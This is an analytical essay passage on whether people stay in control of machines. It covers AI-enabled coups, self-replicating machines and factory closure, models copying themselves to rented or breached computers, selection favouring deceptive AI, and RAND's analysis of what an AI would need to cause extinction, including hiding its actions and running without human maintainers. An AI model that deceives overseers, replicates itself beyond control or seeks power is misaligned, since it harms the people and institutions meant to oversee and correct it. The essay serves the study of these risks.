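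Bryson writes that robots are "fully owned by us", but most people own no robots. Lewis would say that robots belong to some of us, and with that adjustment the two views are compatible. The owner argument is therefore less reassuring than it first appears. Like the five-premise argument, it holds that machines don't dominate anybody, but it leaves open how badly their owners might treat everyone else. It is still more practical than talk of robot rulers, because courts can fine owners and voters can tax them.

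Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described an extreme version in a 2025 report on coups carried out with AI. Someone who seizes a country by force has always needed soldiers and officials to go along with it, and any of them may refuse. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much protection this can give. Suppose a plot needs 200 people, and each has a 2 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is

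0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

or less than 2 percent. If machines do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance is

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

Real conspirators influence one another, so their decisions are not independent, but needing many helpers is still an obstacle. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove that obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers with military systems built to obey him personally. People inside an AI company could secretly train a widely used system to serve them, or keep the most capable models for themselves.

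Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their police and armies, and a ruler who mistreated those people or their families risked being overthrown. An automated army would remove that risk. The ruler would then dominate the population in Pettit's full sense, and the robots would only be the means of doing so.

### When the owners cannot redirect the machines

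The owners are the ones who rule as long as they could give the machines a different aim and have them pursue it. Managers who use a program to set the pace of work in a warehouse meet this condition, because they can change the schedule. So does a ruler with a robot army, if the army would stand down when he ordered it to.

The port's directors pass the test only if their supplier can change the program's target. In that case the supplier may have more control over the port than its owners do, so the owner argument is right that people are in charge but wrong about which people. If nobody can change the target, the port still has owners but no human runs it. The Roman in Wiener's example also had full legal ownership of his slave, but that didn't help him know which of the slave's advice to ignore. Bryson points out that people specify how a robot learns, but the GPT-4o experiments show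 that those who choose a model's training may not know what the model will do.

The case is less clear when owners compete. Suppose the directors of every port can change its program, but any port that slows down for the sake of small ships loses its customers. A government can restore control by setting the same rule for all the ports, provided its officials still understand ports well enough to write one. If no government can, the owners get the profits without deciding how the system as a whole develops. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the debate about AI and power has often focused on a small group of people gaining power at everyone else's expense. They think power could also pass to AI systems at the expense of people generally, and mention that some systems might effectively own themselves.

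Later in the same lectures, Lewis argues that people who rule others could end up ruled by nature themselves. He imagines rulers who can shape other people's values as they please and who no longer accept any values as binding on themselves. In his view, only their own impulses, which they did not choose, would be left to guide them. His argument is about morality and doesn't show that machines would escape anyone's control. But he agrees with Wiener that a person can have enormous power over others without being in charge of how it is used.

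A ruler with an automated army may be the least secure owner. One commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who seizes power this way has to trust the AI systems that do it, and can't easily use people to keep them in check. If training had left the systems with a different aim from the ruler's, a coup would make it easier for them to take power themselves. A ruler with human soldiers could order them to disable a machine that misbehaved, but one who had replaced his soldiers would have to give that order to other machines, which might be copies of the same model with the same fault.

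## Machines that make machines

A ruler who distrusted his robot army could stop ordering new robots and wait for the old ones to wear out, if people built them. Premise 5 is the general claim that people assemble machines and can stop. The premise has to hold for future machines as well as present ones, so it matters whether a machine could make another like itself. A system self-replicates if it makes a working copy of itself that can make further copies.

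### The clover and the bee

In *Erewhon*, Butler compared machines, which need people to build them, with red clover, which sets seed only if a bumblebee carries pollen from flower to flower. The clover still has a reproductive system, which includes the bee, and machines might have one that includes people.

Butler argued that few living things directly make their own kind, so machines can't be said not to reproduce just because they don't either. The machine that stamps out thimbles is not a thimble, and no thimble will ever make another, but a butterfly doesn't directly make a butterfly. It lays an egg, which becomes a caterpillar and then a chrysalis before there is a second butterfly. Butler granted that the machines of his day had only "the germ of a true reproductive system". Elsewhere in *Erewhon*, the writer of the treatise against machines says he fears how fast machines are changing,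 not any existing machine.

As clover shows, something can reproduce even if it needs another species to do so. Premise 5 therefore needs more support than the fact that people assemble the machines. A population of machines can grow because people build more of them, just as a clover field grows because bees pollinate it, and the machines can crowd out other things as their numbers grow.

But the comparison doesn't address the second half of the premise, that people build the machines. A bee visits the flower for nectar without knowing that it is pollinating anything, so it can't decide to stop or agree with other bees to let the clover die out. People know what they are building and have sometimes agreed to stop. Within ten years of the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, factories in rich countries had stopped making refrigerators that used CFCs.

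The bee also contributes much less than an engineer does, because it only moves pollen, and the seed carries what is needed to grow the next plant. The plan for a refrigerator, by contrast, is in drawings, computer files and the heads of the people who make it. A machine that carried its own plan and could act on it would need people less than Butler's machines did.

### Von Neumann's machine

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design the first electronic computers, worked out how a machine could be organised to copy itself. Many people thought this was impossible. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) lists several of their reasons, the most interesting being the threat of infinite regress. To copy itself, a machine needs a description of itself. The description is part of the machine, so a complete description must include a description of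 the description, and so on without end.

An invented example makes the difficulty exact. Suppose a machine has 1,000 parts, the description needs one line for each part, and every line of the description counts as a part too. If the description is *L* lines long, then

*L* = 1,000 + *L*

and no number satisfies this.

Von Neumann avoided the problem by giving the machine four components. A constructor reads a description and builds whatever it describes from the parts available. A copier duplicates a description mark for mark without acting on it. A controller runs the other two in the right order. The description itself covers the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not the description. Replication then takes three steps:

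1. The controller feeds the description to the constructor, which follows it as instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
2. The controller feeds the same description to the copier, which makes a duplicate.
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches the machine on.

The new machine has everything the old one had, including the means to repeat the process. The machine uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as data to copy. In the example, 1,000 lines are enough because the copier can copy the description without interpreting it, just as a photocopier can duplicate a recipe in a language nobody nearby reads.

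Living cells do something very similar. Some of their machinery uses genes as instructions for making proteins, and other machinery copies the DNA regardless of what it codes for. Von Neumann lectured on his scheme in 1948, five years before James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA. Biologists now use von Neumann's scheme to describe what an artificial cell must do. According to *Building a community to engineer synthetic cells and organelles from the bottom-up*, one of the field's hardest problems is still joining the system that carries the information to a cell-like body that can replicate.

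Given the right description, von Neumann's constructor could build something more complicated than itself. He wanted it to be able to build any machine of finite size from the kinds of parts it used, as long as the parts didn't run out. This answers another objection on NASA's list, that a machine can make only things simpler than itself, just as a car plant makes cars that could never make a car plant. Von Neumann largely didn't address where the description of a more complicated machine would come from.

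In von Neumann's first, informal version, the machine moves about among spare parts. It picks one up, checks whether it is the part its instruction tape calls for, and throws it back if not. His friend Stanisław Ulam suggested a version that mathematicians could treat rigorously, set on an endless checkerboard. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its current state and the states of its four neighbours. Von Neumann showed that a pattern on this board could compute, build other patterns and build a copy of itself, though he died before finishing his write-up.

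A machine that makes itself is therefore not a contradiction, so premise 5, if true, isn't true by definition. But the proof shows little about engineering, because it assumes an unlimited supply of materials. Blank squares take no work to produce and are always available, and the informal version assumes a sea already filled with exactly the right parts.

### What experimenters have had to supply

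Von Neumann pointed out that replication is trivial if the starting parts are complicated enough. The NASA study gives the hypothetical example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise finished. For this reason Hod Lipson, an engineer who has built several self-replicating machines, describes self-replication in The Engineer as a continuum, not something a system either has or lacks. Where a demonstration falls on that continuum depends on what the experimenters provided.

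*How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* describes an early device made of wooden blocks. Lionel Penrose cut two kinds of block with interlocking surfaces, so that they linked up in a chain when shaken together. A later robot, made of Lego, came closer to what people usually imagine. It followed lines on the floor, found four ready-made sections and joined them into a working copy of itself. But according to *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications*, the experimenters had already loaded the program into the copy, so they had done the job that von Neumann assigned to the copier.

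Lipson's group at Cornell University built the best-known example. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) describes a robot made of cubes that swivel and grip one another with electromagnets. A tower of four cubes bends over, picks up loose cubes and stacks them into a second tower. According to a caption from the article, reproduced in the blog post *Robotics* (2005), the process took about two and a half minutes, and people intervened only to restock two "feeding" points. The cubes drew their power from contacts in the table, according to Cornell's press release, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005). The robot arranged the cubes, but people supplied them, provided the electricity and determined where each cube had to be.

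In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) let cells from frog embryos form small clusters, which swim by beating the tiny hairs on their surface. As the clusters move around the dish, they push loose cells into heaps, which grow into new clusters that also swim (Science News, *Tiny living machines called xenobots can create copies of themselves*). The parents contribute no material to their offspring, which is unusual among living things. An AI program searched for parent shapes that would keep the replication going longer and found one that looks like Pac-Man. The University of Vermont reports that clusters of this shape had descendants down to great-great-grandchildren.

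Here Kriegman and colleagues supplied a dish of loose frog cells, which are far more complicated than any cube. They did not have to alter the cells' genes or breed them for the behaviour. But the process does not copy a description of the cluster. The parents' Pac-Man shape came from the laboratory, and the heaps of cells they pushed together grew into ordinary spheres.

The most recent of these experiments, *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024), used powered rods about 28 centimetres long that can stretch to 43, with magnets at their ends. Under its rules, a growing robot could get physical help only from other robots made of the same rods, and people could provide only energy and robot parts. Six rods crawled together into a star and a triangle, which joined into a flat shape. The flat shape dropped off a ledge and folded itself into a pyramid with a triangular base.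 The pyramid picked up a seventh rod and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster down a gentle slope. In another test, one of these robots let go of a rod with a flat battery and replaced it with a fresh one it had found.

In the step closest to reproduction, a finished robot stood on a platform, reached down through a slot like a crane and lifted a flat shape so that it could close into a new pyramid. After the last change to the set-up, this worked in three of ten attempts. But a person at a keyboard steered the rods in every physical experiment, and the robots had no description of themselves. The operator, who needed a lot of practice, came closest to playing the part of von Neumann's controller.

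Wyder and colleagues also ran 2,000 simulations in which the rods received random commands for 20 minutes. The flat shape formed in 44 percent of them, but the pyramid never did. The researchers argue that the pyramid would have formed with enough time, since the human operator made it on the sixth try after the final adjustment. The operator's success shows that the rods can form a pyramid, but it is weak evidence of how long random commands would take, because the operator was trained.

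They give a reason for pursuing the idea that bears directly on premise 5. They think people will come to depend on so many complicated robots that human engineers won't be able to maintain them all, so the robots will have to look after themselves. They want to take people out of the process for people's own convenience. So far, people make every rod, and the materials for each one cost more than $200.

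### A factory on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a team of engineers and scientists met at Santa Clara University in California to consider how NASA might use automation. Part of the team designed a factory that would land on the Moon and build more factories. An earlier working group had imagined making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that group's estimate that a 100-ton plant that could not reproduce would need 6,000 years to make them.

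The team proposed to approach the goal in four phases, each of which takes something away from what people supply.

| Phase | What people supply | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Finished parts and subassemblies | Build a copy of itself, which must then build another |
| B | More kinds of finished parts | Build useful products as well as copies |
| C | Metal bars, sheets and ingots | Make all its own parts, including those of the machines that make parts |
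| D | Ores and soil as they occur in nature | Extract and refine all its own materials too |

The team called the second copy in Phase A the fertility test, because it shows that the first copy inherited the ability to reproduce. The Cornell cubes and Wyder's rods belong in Phase A at best. The team expected Phase C to be much harder than A or B, and Phase D to be the hardest.

The lunar factory was a Phase D design. A "seed" of about 100 tonnes would land and unpack itself within a year. Some of its robots would melt lunar soil into paving slabs with focused sunlight, while others dug up more soil for a chemical plant to separate into useful elements. Other machines would cast, cut and assemble parts under a canopy of solar cells. Once it was running, the seed would produce its own weight in components every year.

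If each factory builds one copy a year, the number of factories doubles annually. NASA's calculation gives 512 factories by the tenth working year, with a combined output of 51,200 tonnes a year. The team called its figures crude estimates and the design a proof of principle, and nobody has built such a factory. People could still be in charge of factories that replicate, since the team noted that people on Earth could run one by remote control, or live in it and help it reproduce.

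The study warned that a compact machine replicating freely on Earth could compete with people for living space and energy, much as invasive ants compete with native ones, and might bury people in its waste. It discussed selling only "mule" factories, which lack some software or process they need to reproduce, as a safeguard. The team thought this would lead to a black market in kits for restoring the missing piece, and doubted that any government or company could hold the technology back for long.

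### Closure

The mule factory relies on incomplete closure. Engineers use "closure" to mean the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that a replicating system supplies without outside help. A system with full closure can reproduce without people, but one with partial closure stops reproducing when the outside supply stops.

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, report that researchers in early studies of manufacturing in space thought 90 to 96 percent closure was achievable for some products. Engineers call the remaining parts, such as ball bearings, precision instruments and microchips, "vitamin parts".

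Suppose closure is 96 percent by weight. Each tonne of output then contains 40 kilograms of parts from outside. If people supply 4 tonnes of parts a year, output cannot exceed

4 ÷ (1 − 0.96) = 100 tonnes a year

however much ore and sunlight there is. At 99 percent closure the same 4 tonnes would allow 400 tonnes, and at 99.9 percent they would allow 4,000. Only at 100 percent does the limit disappear, because the system then needs no supply.

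A 100-tonne factory with 96 percent closure needs 4 tonnes of vitamin parts, which people supply from outside, to make a copy of itself. If the population started with one factory and doubled every year, there would be 512 factories at the start of the tenth year, and they would need 2,048 tonnes of these parts to double again. If people kept sending only 4 tonnes a year, the factories could complete just one new factory each year, and there would be ten instead of 512. People who control the vitamin parts therefore control how fast the population grows, even if those parts make up only a twenty-fifth of each factory's mass.

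The last few percent of materials from Earth are also the hardest to replace. The NASA team calculated that a factory would have to process 2 to 14 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of output to supply more than 90 percent of its own materials. To supply all of them, it would have to process 45 kilograms if its design used 18 chemical elements, and nearly 3,000 if it used 84, because some of those elements are so rare on the Moon. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 or 95 percent and send the rest from Earth.

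Microchips are a bigger problem than their weight suggests. Making a few ounces of chips takes many tons of equipment, so a factory that made its own would also have to make that equipment and the machines that produce it. Freitas and Merkle think the difficulty would be much smaller for machines that built things atom by atom, but such machines were only designs.

More recent work assumes that closure would come gradually. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* models a lunar industry that starts well short of replicating itself, with people steering the equipment from Earth. It makes more and more of what it needs until it needs nothing more from Earth. In the model, landing about 12 tonnes over roughly 20 years is enough to reach that point. The model shows what would follow if every stage worked, but nobody has tried the stages.

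One system, industry as a whole, already makes nearly all its own parts. Freitas and Merkle quote the argument that American factories, taken together, must be able to produce more factories, or else "where did they come from?" Critics reply that the factories depend on people, who also have to reproduce. Freitas and Merkle answer that an economy that makes its whole structure is self-replicating whether people or programs control it. If so, machines have been replicating for a long time, and Butler was right about them. But people run these factories, and premise 5 relies on that fact. Even if machines produced all their own metal and energy, they would not be independent while people still supplied the work and the instructions.

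Partial closure doesn't guarantee that people can stop the process either. Humans can't make vitamin C, but we reproduce without difficulty because it is in fruit and nobody can withhold it. People are protected when the missing part comes from someone who can refuse to supply it. This protection weakens if many rival companies make the part, since each loses a sale by refusing, and it works slowly if the machines have a ten-year stock.

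### Copying software

Freitas and Merkle cite computer viruses as proof that an artificial system can supply all the instructions it needs to replicate. A virus copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone directing it. But it makes none of the computers it runs on and generates none of their power, so closure can be complete for instructions and absent for hardware and energy.

AI models are in the same position. Any computer with enough storage can copy a trained model exactly. A model needs only the copier from von Neumann's design, because people have already built the data centre that the constructor would otherwise have to make. Software can therefore replicate far faster than a lunar factory could, but only until it runs out of hardware. Suppose a model needs eight chips to run, a data centre has 80,000, and each running copy starts another every hour. Starting from one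 copy, the model reaches the data centre's limit of 10,000 copies within 14 hours, and the number can't rise until somebody installs more chips.

A program could still spread to other computers by renting them or breaking into them. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published tests of whether AI models had the skills to do this. The best models could rent computing power and copy model files out of weakly protected systems, but they had more trouble passing identity checks and keeping a copy running for a long time. By the end of the year it reported that success on its replication tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent, although it thought a real attempt was still unlikely to succeed. Models have become more capable since then. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 gained unauthorized access to computers, which is one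 of the things a self-spreading program would have to do.

For software, then, "people can stop making them" is a misleading way to put premise 5, because nobody has to manufacture a second copy of a model as they would a second welding arm. People would instead have to deny the copy places to run, either by shutting down the computers it could use or by ceasing to make chips. The first would require knowing which computers those were and being able to spare them, and the second would stop many other things that need chips. A copy that paid its bills with money it had earned online might look like any other customer to the company renting out the computers.

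### Whether machines could evolve

Machines could evolve as animals do if they met the conditions for natural selection, which the American biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals have to differ from one another, the differences have to affect how many offspring they leave, and the offspring have to resemble their parents. These conditions don't require genes or flesh. They also don't require individuals to reproduce unaided, so machines could meet them with people's help, as many plants do with the help of bees.

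A small advantage is enough if it lasts. In an invented example, two versions of a delivery robot start out equally common, and customers reorder version B 10 percent more often than version A each year. After 50 years there are

1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117

of version B for each one of version A. The arithmetic is the same whether customers prefer B because it is more careful or because it is better at hiding its mistakes.

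Exact copying doesn't produce evolution, however, because identical copies of a model have no differences for selection to act on. The frog-cell clusters don't evolve either, because the Pac-Man shape helped their descendants but wasn't inherited by them. AI models do vary and inherit traits when companies build new ones from old ones, by training a copy further or by reusing the old model's data and code. Companies build many new models from a popular one and none from an unpopular one.

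In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, applies Lewontin's conditions for natural selection to AI. He expects companies and armies under pressure from rivals to adopt whichever AI systems give them an edge, and to hand over more and more decisions to them. Over many rounds, he thinks, this will favour systems that are good at surviving and spreading, including by deceiving people or gaining power over them, even if no designer wants that result.

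The obvious objection is that designers choose which machines to keep, as breeders choose animals. Wolves became dogs because people kept the tamer ones. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue along these lines in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but they compare it to domestication because people with foresight choose which systems continue. Those people can choose docile systems, so even ruthless competition between companies need not produce selfish machines. A company wants a product that beats its rivals' products and still obeys the company.

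This is a good reply to the idea that competition must make machines selfish, but breeders can select only for what they can see. For centuries farmers in Asia have weeded rice fields by hand, pulling up whatever didn't look like rice. This deliberate selection produced a form of barnyard grass whose young plants look so much like rice that weeders miss them. Developers who discard every model that visibly cheats on a test similarly risk keeping models whose cheating doesn't show. Unlike the farmers, though, they can redesign the test or look inside the model.

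Boudry and Friederich also qualify their reply. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could pose a grave danger to people if they went feral, reproducing without human supervision and competing with one another for resources. The NASA team had suggested an experiment with such a population, letting machine "species" multiply somewhere remote and asking biologists to predict which forms would come to dominate if nobody interfered.

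Robot hardware could evolve only if machines made nearly everything needed to copy themselves, and if the descriptions they passed on sometimes changed. Designers could make such changes rare, for instance by having each machine check its copy of the description and shut down if it found any error. If changes got through anyway, the machines best at staying in operation and copying themselves would become common. Pinker and LeCun's argument that machines lack our evolved drives would not apply to machines that had themselves evolved.

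## How much of the work of making and running machines still needs people

Premise 5 is true today. People assemble machines, and if everyone stopped work tomorrow, the machines would soon stop too. But some stages of production now need very few workers, and some researchers expect the rest to follow within a decade or so. It's also unclear how much this dependence protects people, since human rulers have always needed the people they ruled.

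### One robot, from the warehouse back to the mine

In a factory that makes robot arms, other robots can lift the heavy castings, tighten the bolts and test the finished product. Fanuc, a large Japanese robot maker, has used its own robots this way for decades and has said that some of its production can run unattended for up to 30 days. The claim covers only the work inside its plant, which depends on parts from elsewhere. People usually still thread the cables through a robot's joints, because limp objects are harder for machines to handle than rigid ones.

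A robot's joints contain electric motors and gears. Machines wind the copper coils and cut the gear teeth, while people set up each job, replace worn cutters and work out why a batch went wrong. In a battery plant, machines coat strips of foil, dry them and pack them into cells, and workers seldom touch the product. Running such a plant still takes people who know it well. Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker that had raised billions of dollars, went bankrupt in 2025 after struggling for years to bring its main factory up to the planned output.

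Chipmaking is even more automated. Carriers on ceiling rails move silicon wafers between machines, and much of the human work is keeping the machines running. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee and Ajeya Cotra disagree about how hard those workers would be to replace. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, imagines that everyone in the industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. But he says he doesn't know the industry well enough to hold a strong view. Cotra, who works at METR, replies that companies will profit from training AI on this knowledge while the workers are still there. She also expects AI to get better at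 learning unfamiliar jobs from textbooks and by trial and error.

The metals come from mines. In Western Australia, driverless trucks haul iron ore while controllers watch them from Perth, more than a thousand kilometres away, but mechanics still have to work at the pit. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, many miners dig cobalt for batteries with hand tools. All these stages also need electricity. A few people in a control room can run a large power station, but crews have to go out and repair power lines after a storm.

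Every stage involves repair work, which is hard to automate because the next fault may be unlike the last. The work is also spread across many places. Lee points out that if a product needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the robots can't, even if that is only 1 percent of the job.

### How many robots there are

According to the International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade body, factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 percent more than the year before. The number in use rose by 9 percent to 5 million. At that rate, it would double in about eight years. These figures imply that nearly 200,000 robots went out of use during the year, so almost a third of the new ones replaced old ones. If a ruler stopped ordering robots, the number in use would fall slowly as the old ones wore out.

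South Korea has the most robots relative to its workforce, with 1,066 for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every nine people. The world average is 152, or one for every 66. These ratios don't measure how much of the work robots do, since one welding robot may replace several welders, but even the most automated country still has many people in its factories. New installations are concentrated in China. In May 2026 the International Federation of Robotics, using figures from its 2025 report, put the country's share at 54 percent and its stock at about 2 million industrial robots.

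The number of robots outside factories is growing faster. Sales of professional service robots, which include warehouse robots, rose by 24 percent in 2025 to almost 250,000.

Humanoid robots get the most publicity, but they are a small part of the total. Cotra estimates that companies now make thousands or tens of thousands a year. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) calculated in *The Industrial Explosion* that fewer than 100,000 had ever been made by spring 2025, even counting many companion robots that barely qualify. Makers' plans are much larger than their sales, and current prices are better evidence than targets. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, while Tesla is reportedly aiming for a price of $20,000 for its full-sized Optimus. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* describes humanoids as moving beyond prototypes,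 but says they must match ordinary automation on speed, energy use and maintenance costs to compete with it.

### RAND's study of extinction

If machines still need people, an AI that killed everyone would lose its own support. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by the American research organisation RAND, considered whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

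The team could find no plausible way for an AI to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive. Disease was a more serious threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably come closer to killing everyone, but the AI would then have to reach communities that had cut themselves off, which the team could not rule out. The team came closest to refuting its hypothesis with a scenario in which someone secretly makes a few hundred megatons of extremely powerful greenhouse gases, enough to make the planet uninhabitable, though it was unsure what AI would contribute.

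In all three scenarios, Vermeer and his colleagues concluded, an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without human maintainers

The last of these supports premise 5. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports the study's prediction that, in the disease scenario, the infrastructure AI now relies on would "almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. The AI would then fail before it could reach the survivors. Vermeer still thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. He favours research on AI safety but opposes halting AI development as a precaution.

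*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that those who seize power by force seldom kill everyone. German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam in May 1940, killing about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. The reply argues that an AI could also take control first and then, if it wanted to, cause extinction over any length of time.

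The example leaves out the German army, which had already been fighting in the Netherlands for four days and was ready to take control. An AI would need something to do the army's job. But the reply is right that ruling a country takes far less killing than wiping out its population. RAND's study is about extinction. The Germans ruled the Netherlands for five years while depending on Dutch workers and officials.

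### Factories that build factories

Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote the 2025 report on coups carried out with AI, and Rose Hadshar describe how machines might stop needing people. In what they call a rough research note, they argue that once AI can do people's mental work, physical production will go through three stages.

In the first, AI systems direct human workers. Someone repairing a pump might wear a camera and an earpiece, and the system would tell them which bolt to loosen. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that advice like this could double the average worker's output, that better planning could triple a firm's output, and that the number of manual workers could double as people who lost office jobs moved into manual work. Together these gains multiply to 12, which they round to about ten. The estimate looks generous, because the first two figures rest largely on comparing average workers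 and firms with the best ones, and advice alone may not reproduce what makes the best ones good.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and factories full of robots build more such factories. Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how fast this could happen. The first uses the fact that American manufacturers in 2022 added value equal to about half the worth of their buildings and equipment. This suggests that they could duplicate their equipment in about two years if they made nothing else, and better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. The second assumes a $100,000 humanoid robot that works day and night and does $240,000 worth of labour a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. After allowing for the cost and delay of building new factories, and for savings on human planning and design, the doubling time is again about a year. By comparison, the world's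 stock of robots last took six years to double.

They expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. In other industries, production has typically had to double between one and five times for costs to halve, and halving a robot's cost would roughly halve the time robots take to double in number. With three doublings for each halving, and one year for the first doubling, nine doublings would take

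3 × 1 + 3 × ½ + 3 × ¼ = 5¼ years

and there would be 512 times as many robots as at the start. NASA's lunar factories, which didn't improve, needed nine years for the same growth. But if the series continues, the total never reaches six years however many doublings one adds, so the pattern must break down at some point.

Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the fastest plausible time for machines to double in number, because fruit flies can do so in days and rats in about six weeks. Growth this fast would come in their third stage, when very small machines build things almost atom by atom. They assume that raw materials won't run short and that the other equipment factories need will improve along with robots, but they acknowledge that one slow-improving kind of equipment could hold everything back. They also note that people might decide not to let the process go that far.

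*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar rate from more detailed data. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, used US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He applied von Neumann's method for finding the fastest an economy can grow if it puts everything it makes back into production. He calculated that with robots doing all the work, the economy would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time.

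A hypothetical economy shows how much faster the stock of machines could grow if they didn't need workers. Each year, the machines produce goods worth 60 percent of their own value, and 8 percent of them wear out. If people consume four-fifths of the output, as they do in the United States now, 12 percent is left for new machines, so the stock grows by 12 − 8 = 4 percent a year and doubles in about 18 years. If people consume nothing, it grows by 60 − 8 = 52 percent a year and doubles in about 20 months. Investing that much today would be pointless because there would be no one to work in the new factories.

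Binder expects growth to start more slowly than one doubling a year because few suitable robots exist now. He thinks the whole economy's output would take several years to double the first time, and electricity generation about four. His calculation assumes an AI that can do any work a person can at a competitive cost, and he says present systems are not close to this. Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is a podcast interview with Binder. The person who shared it on an online forum commented that Binder's analyses show such growth to be possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Binder's longer technical account, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, acknowledges that most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best.

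Critics doubt that better AI will make the assumption about robots true. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* says that most accounts of an explosion in AI abilities never specify which problems in robotics remain, and assume that a superintelligence would solve them. Binder answers that people have long done skilled work through remote-controlled machines, from handling radioactive material to surgery, so the machinery must already be good enough. This is good evidence that robot bodies can do skilled work with a competent operator, but weaker evidence that they can do it cheaply and for years on end, since Binder himself says remote control was worth paying for only where a person couldn't be present.

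Economists also object that a few tasks only people can do might hold back all the others. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains that an economy with such a bottleneck would get less and less from each extra machine worker, so growth would trail off, although automating new tasks fast enough could offset this. Binder replies that if people must still do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of people. This assumes that they can learn the job, and a laid-off accountant might find it difficult to learn to repair chipmaking machines. Even if Binder is right, the larger economy would be no less dependent on people, because every part of it would still stop if they refused to do that one task.

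### When AI could do without people

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a definition of when that dependence ends. AI would be self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, AI systems and their robots, mines, power plants and chip factories could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely. In the engineers' terms, this is full closure. She thinks it might happen within five years and more likely than not will within ten. In his discussion with her, Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His middle estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

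Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about what is holding humanoid robots back. Cotra suspects it is mostly their software. If so, better AI would make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies also fall well short, especially the hands, which lack a human hand's sense of touch. He worries even more about durability, since a person can work for decades while a robot might need a new elbow motor after a week.

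Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot doing the work of a $30-an-hour employee around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. If its elbow failed after seven days, it would have earned $5,040 (168 hours at $30 an hour). The robot would still be worth having if the repair took an hour and cost $200, but not if each breakdown meant sending it back to the factory for $6,000. Lee's argument therefore depends on how much repairs will cost and, where it concerns self-sufficiency, on whether robots can do them.

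Lee has been too optimistic about robots before. Six years before their conversation, he wrote about Starship's small delivery robots, which already worked well, and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He expects firms to keep choosing cheap specialised machines that do 95 or 99 percent of a job and paying someone to do the rest. Cotra thinks AI companies would automate their own supply chain much faster, because they are keen on new technology and face little regulation. That seems right for designing chips but less so for mining copper or repairing power lines, although she suggests that AI companies could take over suppliers that moved too slowly.

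Neither forecast rests on much data. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees, but Cotra says someone still has to map the whole chain and count them. She wants to track that number as it falls. She thinks it matters a great deal whether an AI needs a million people or a thousand, because it could find or coerce a thousand much more easily. Lee doubts that a few thousand would ever be enough unless robots could replace people almost entirely, because the remaining jobs are spread over so much of the world.

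### Needing people and ruling them

A ruler can depend on people and still dominate them, like the Roman who relied on his clever slave. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that the governed always have more force than their governors, so governors must rely on opinion. Soldiers obey a king partly because each expects the others to obey him. Cotra thinks AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while still needing people for important physical tasks.

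Premise 5 gives much stronger protection against extinction. An AI that needs even ten thousand people couldn't survive if everyone died, and if RAND is right, it probably couldn't finish killing everyone either. But it could have a lot of power over the other eight billion, and over the ten thousand as well, if it had some way to keep them working.

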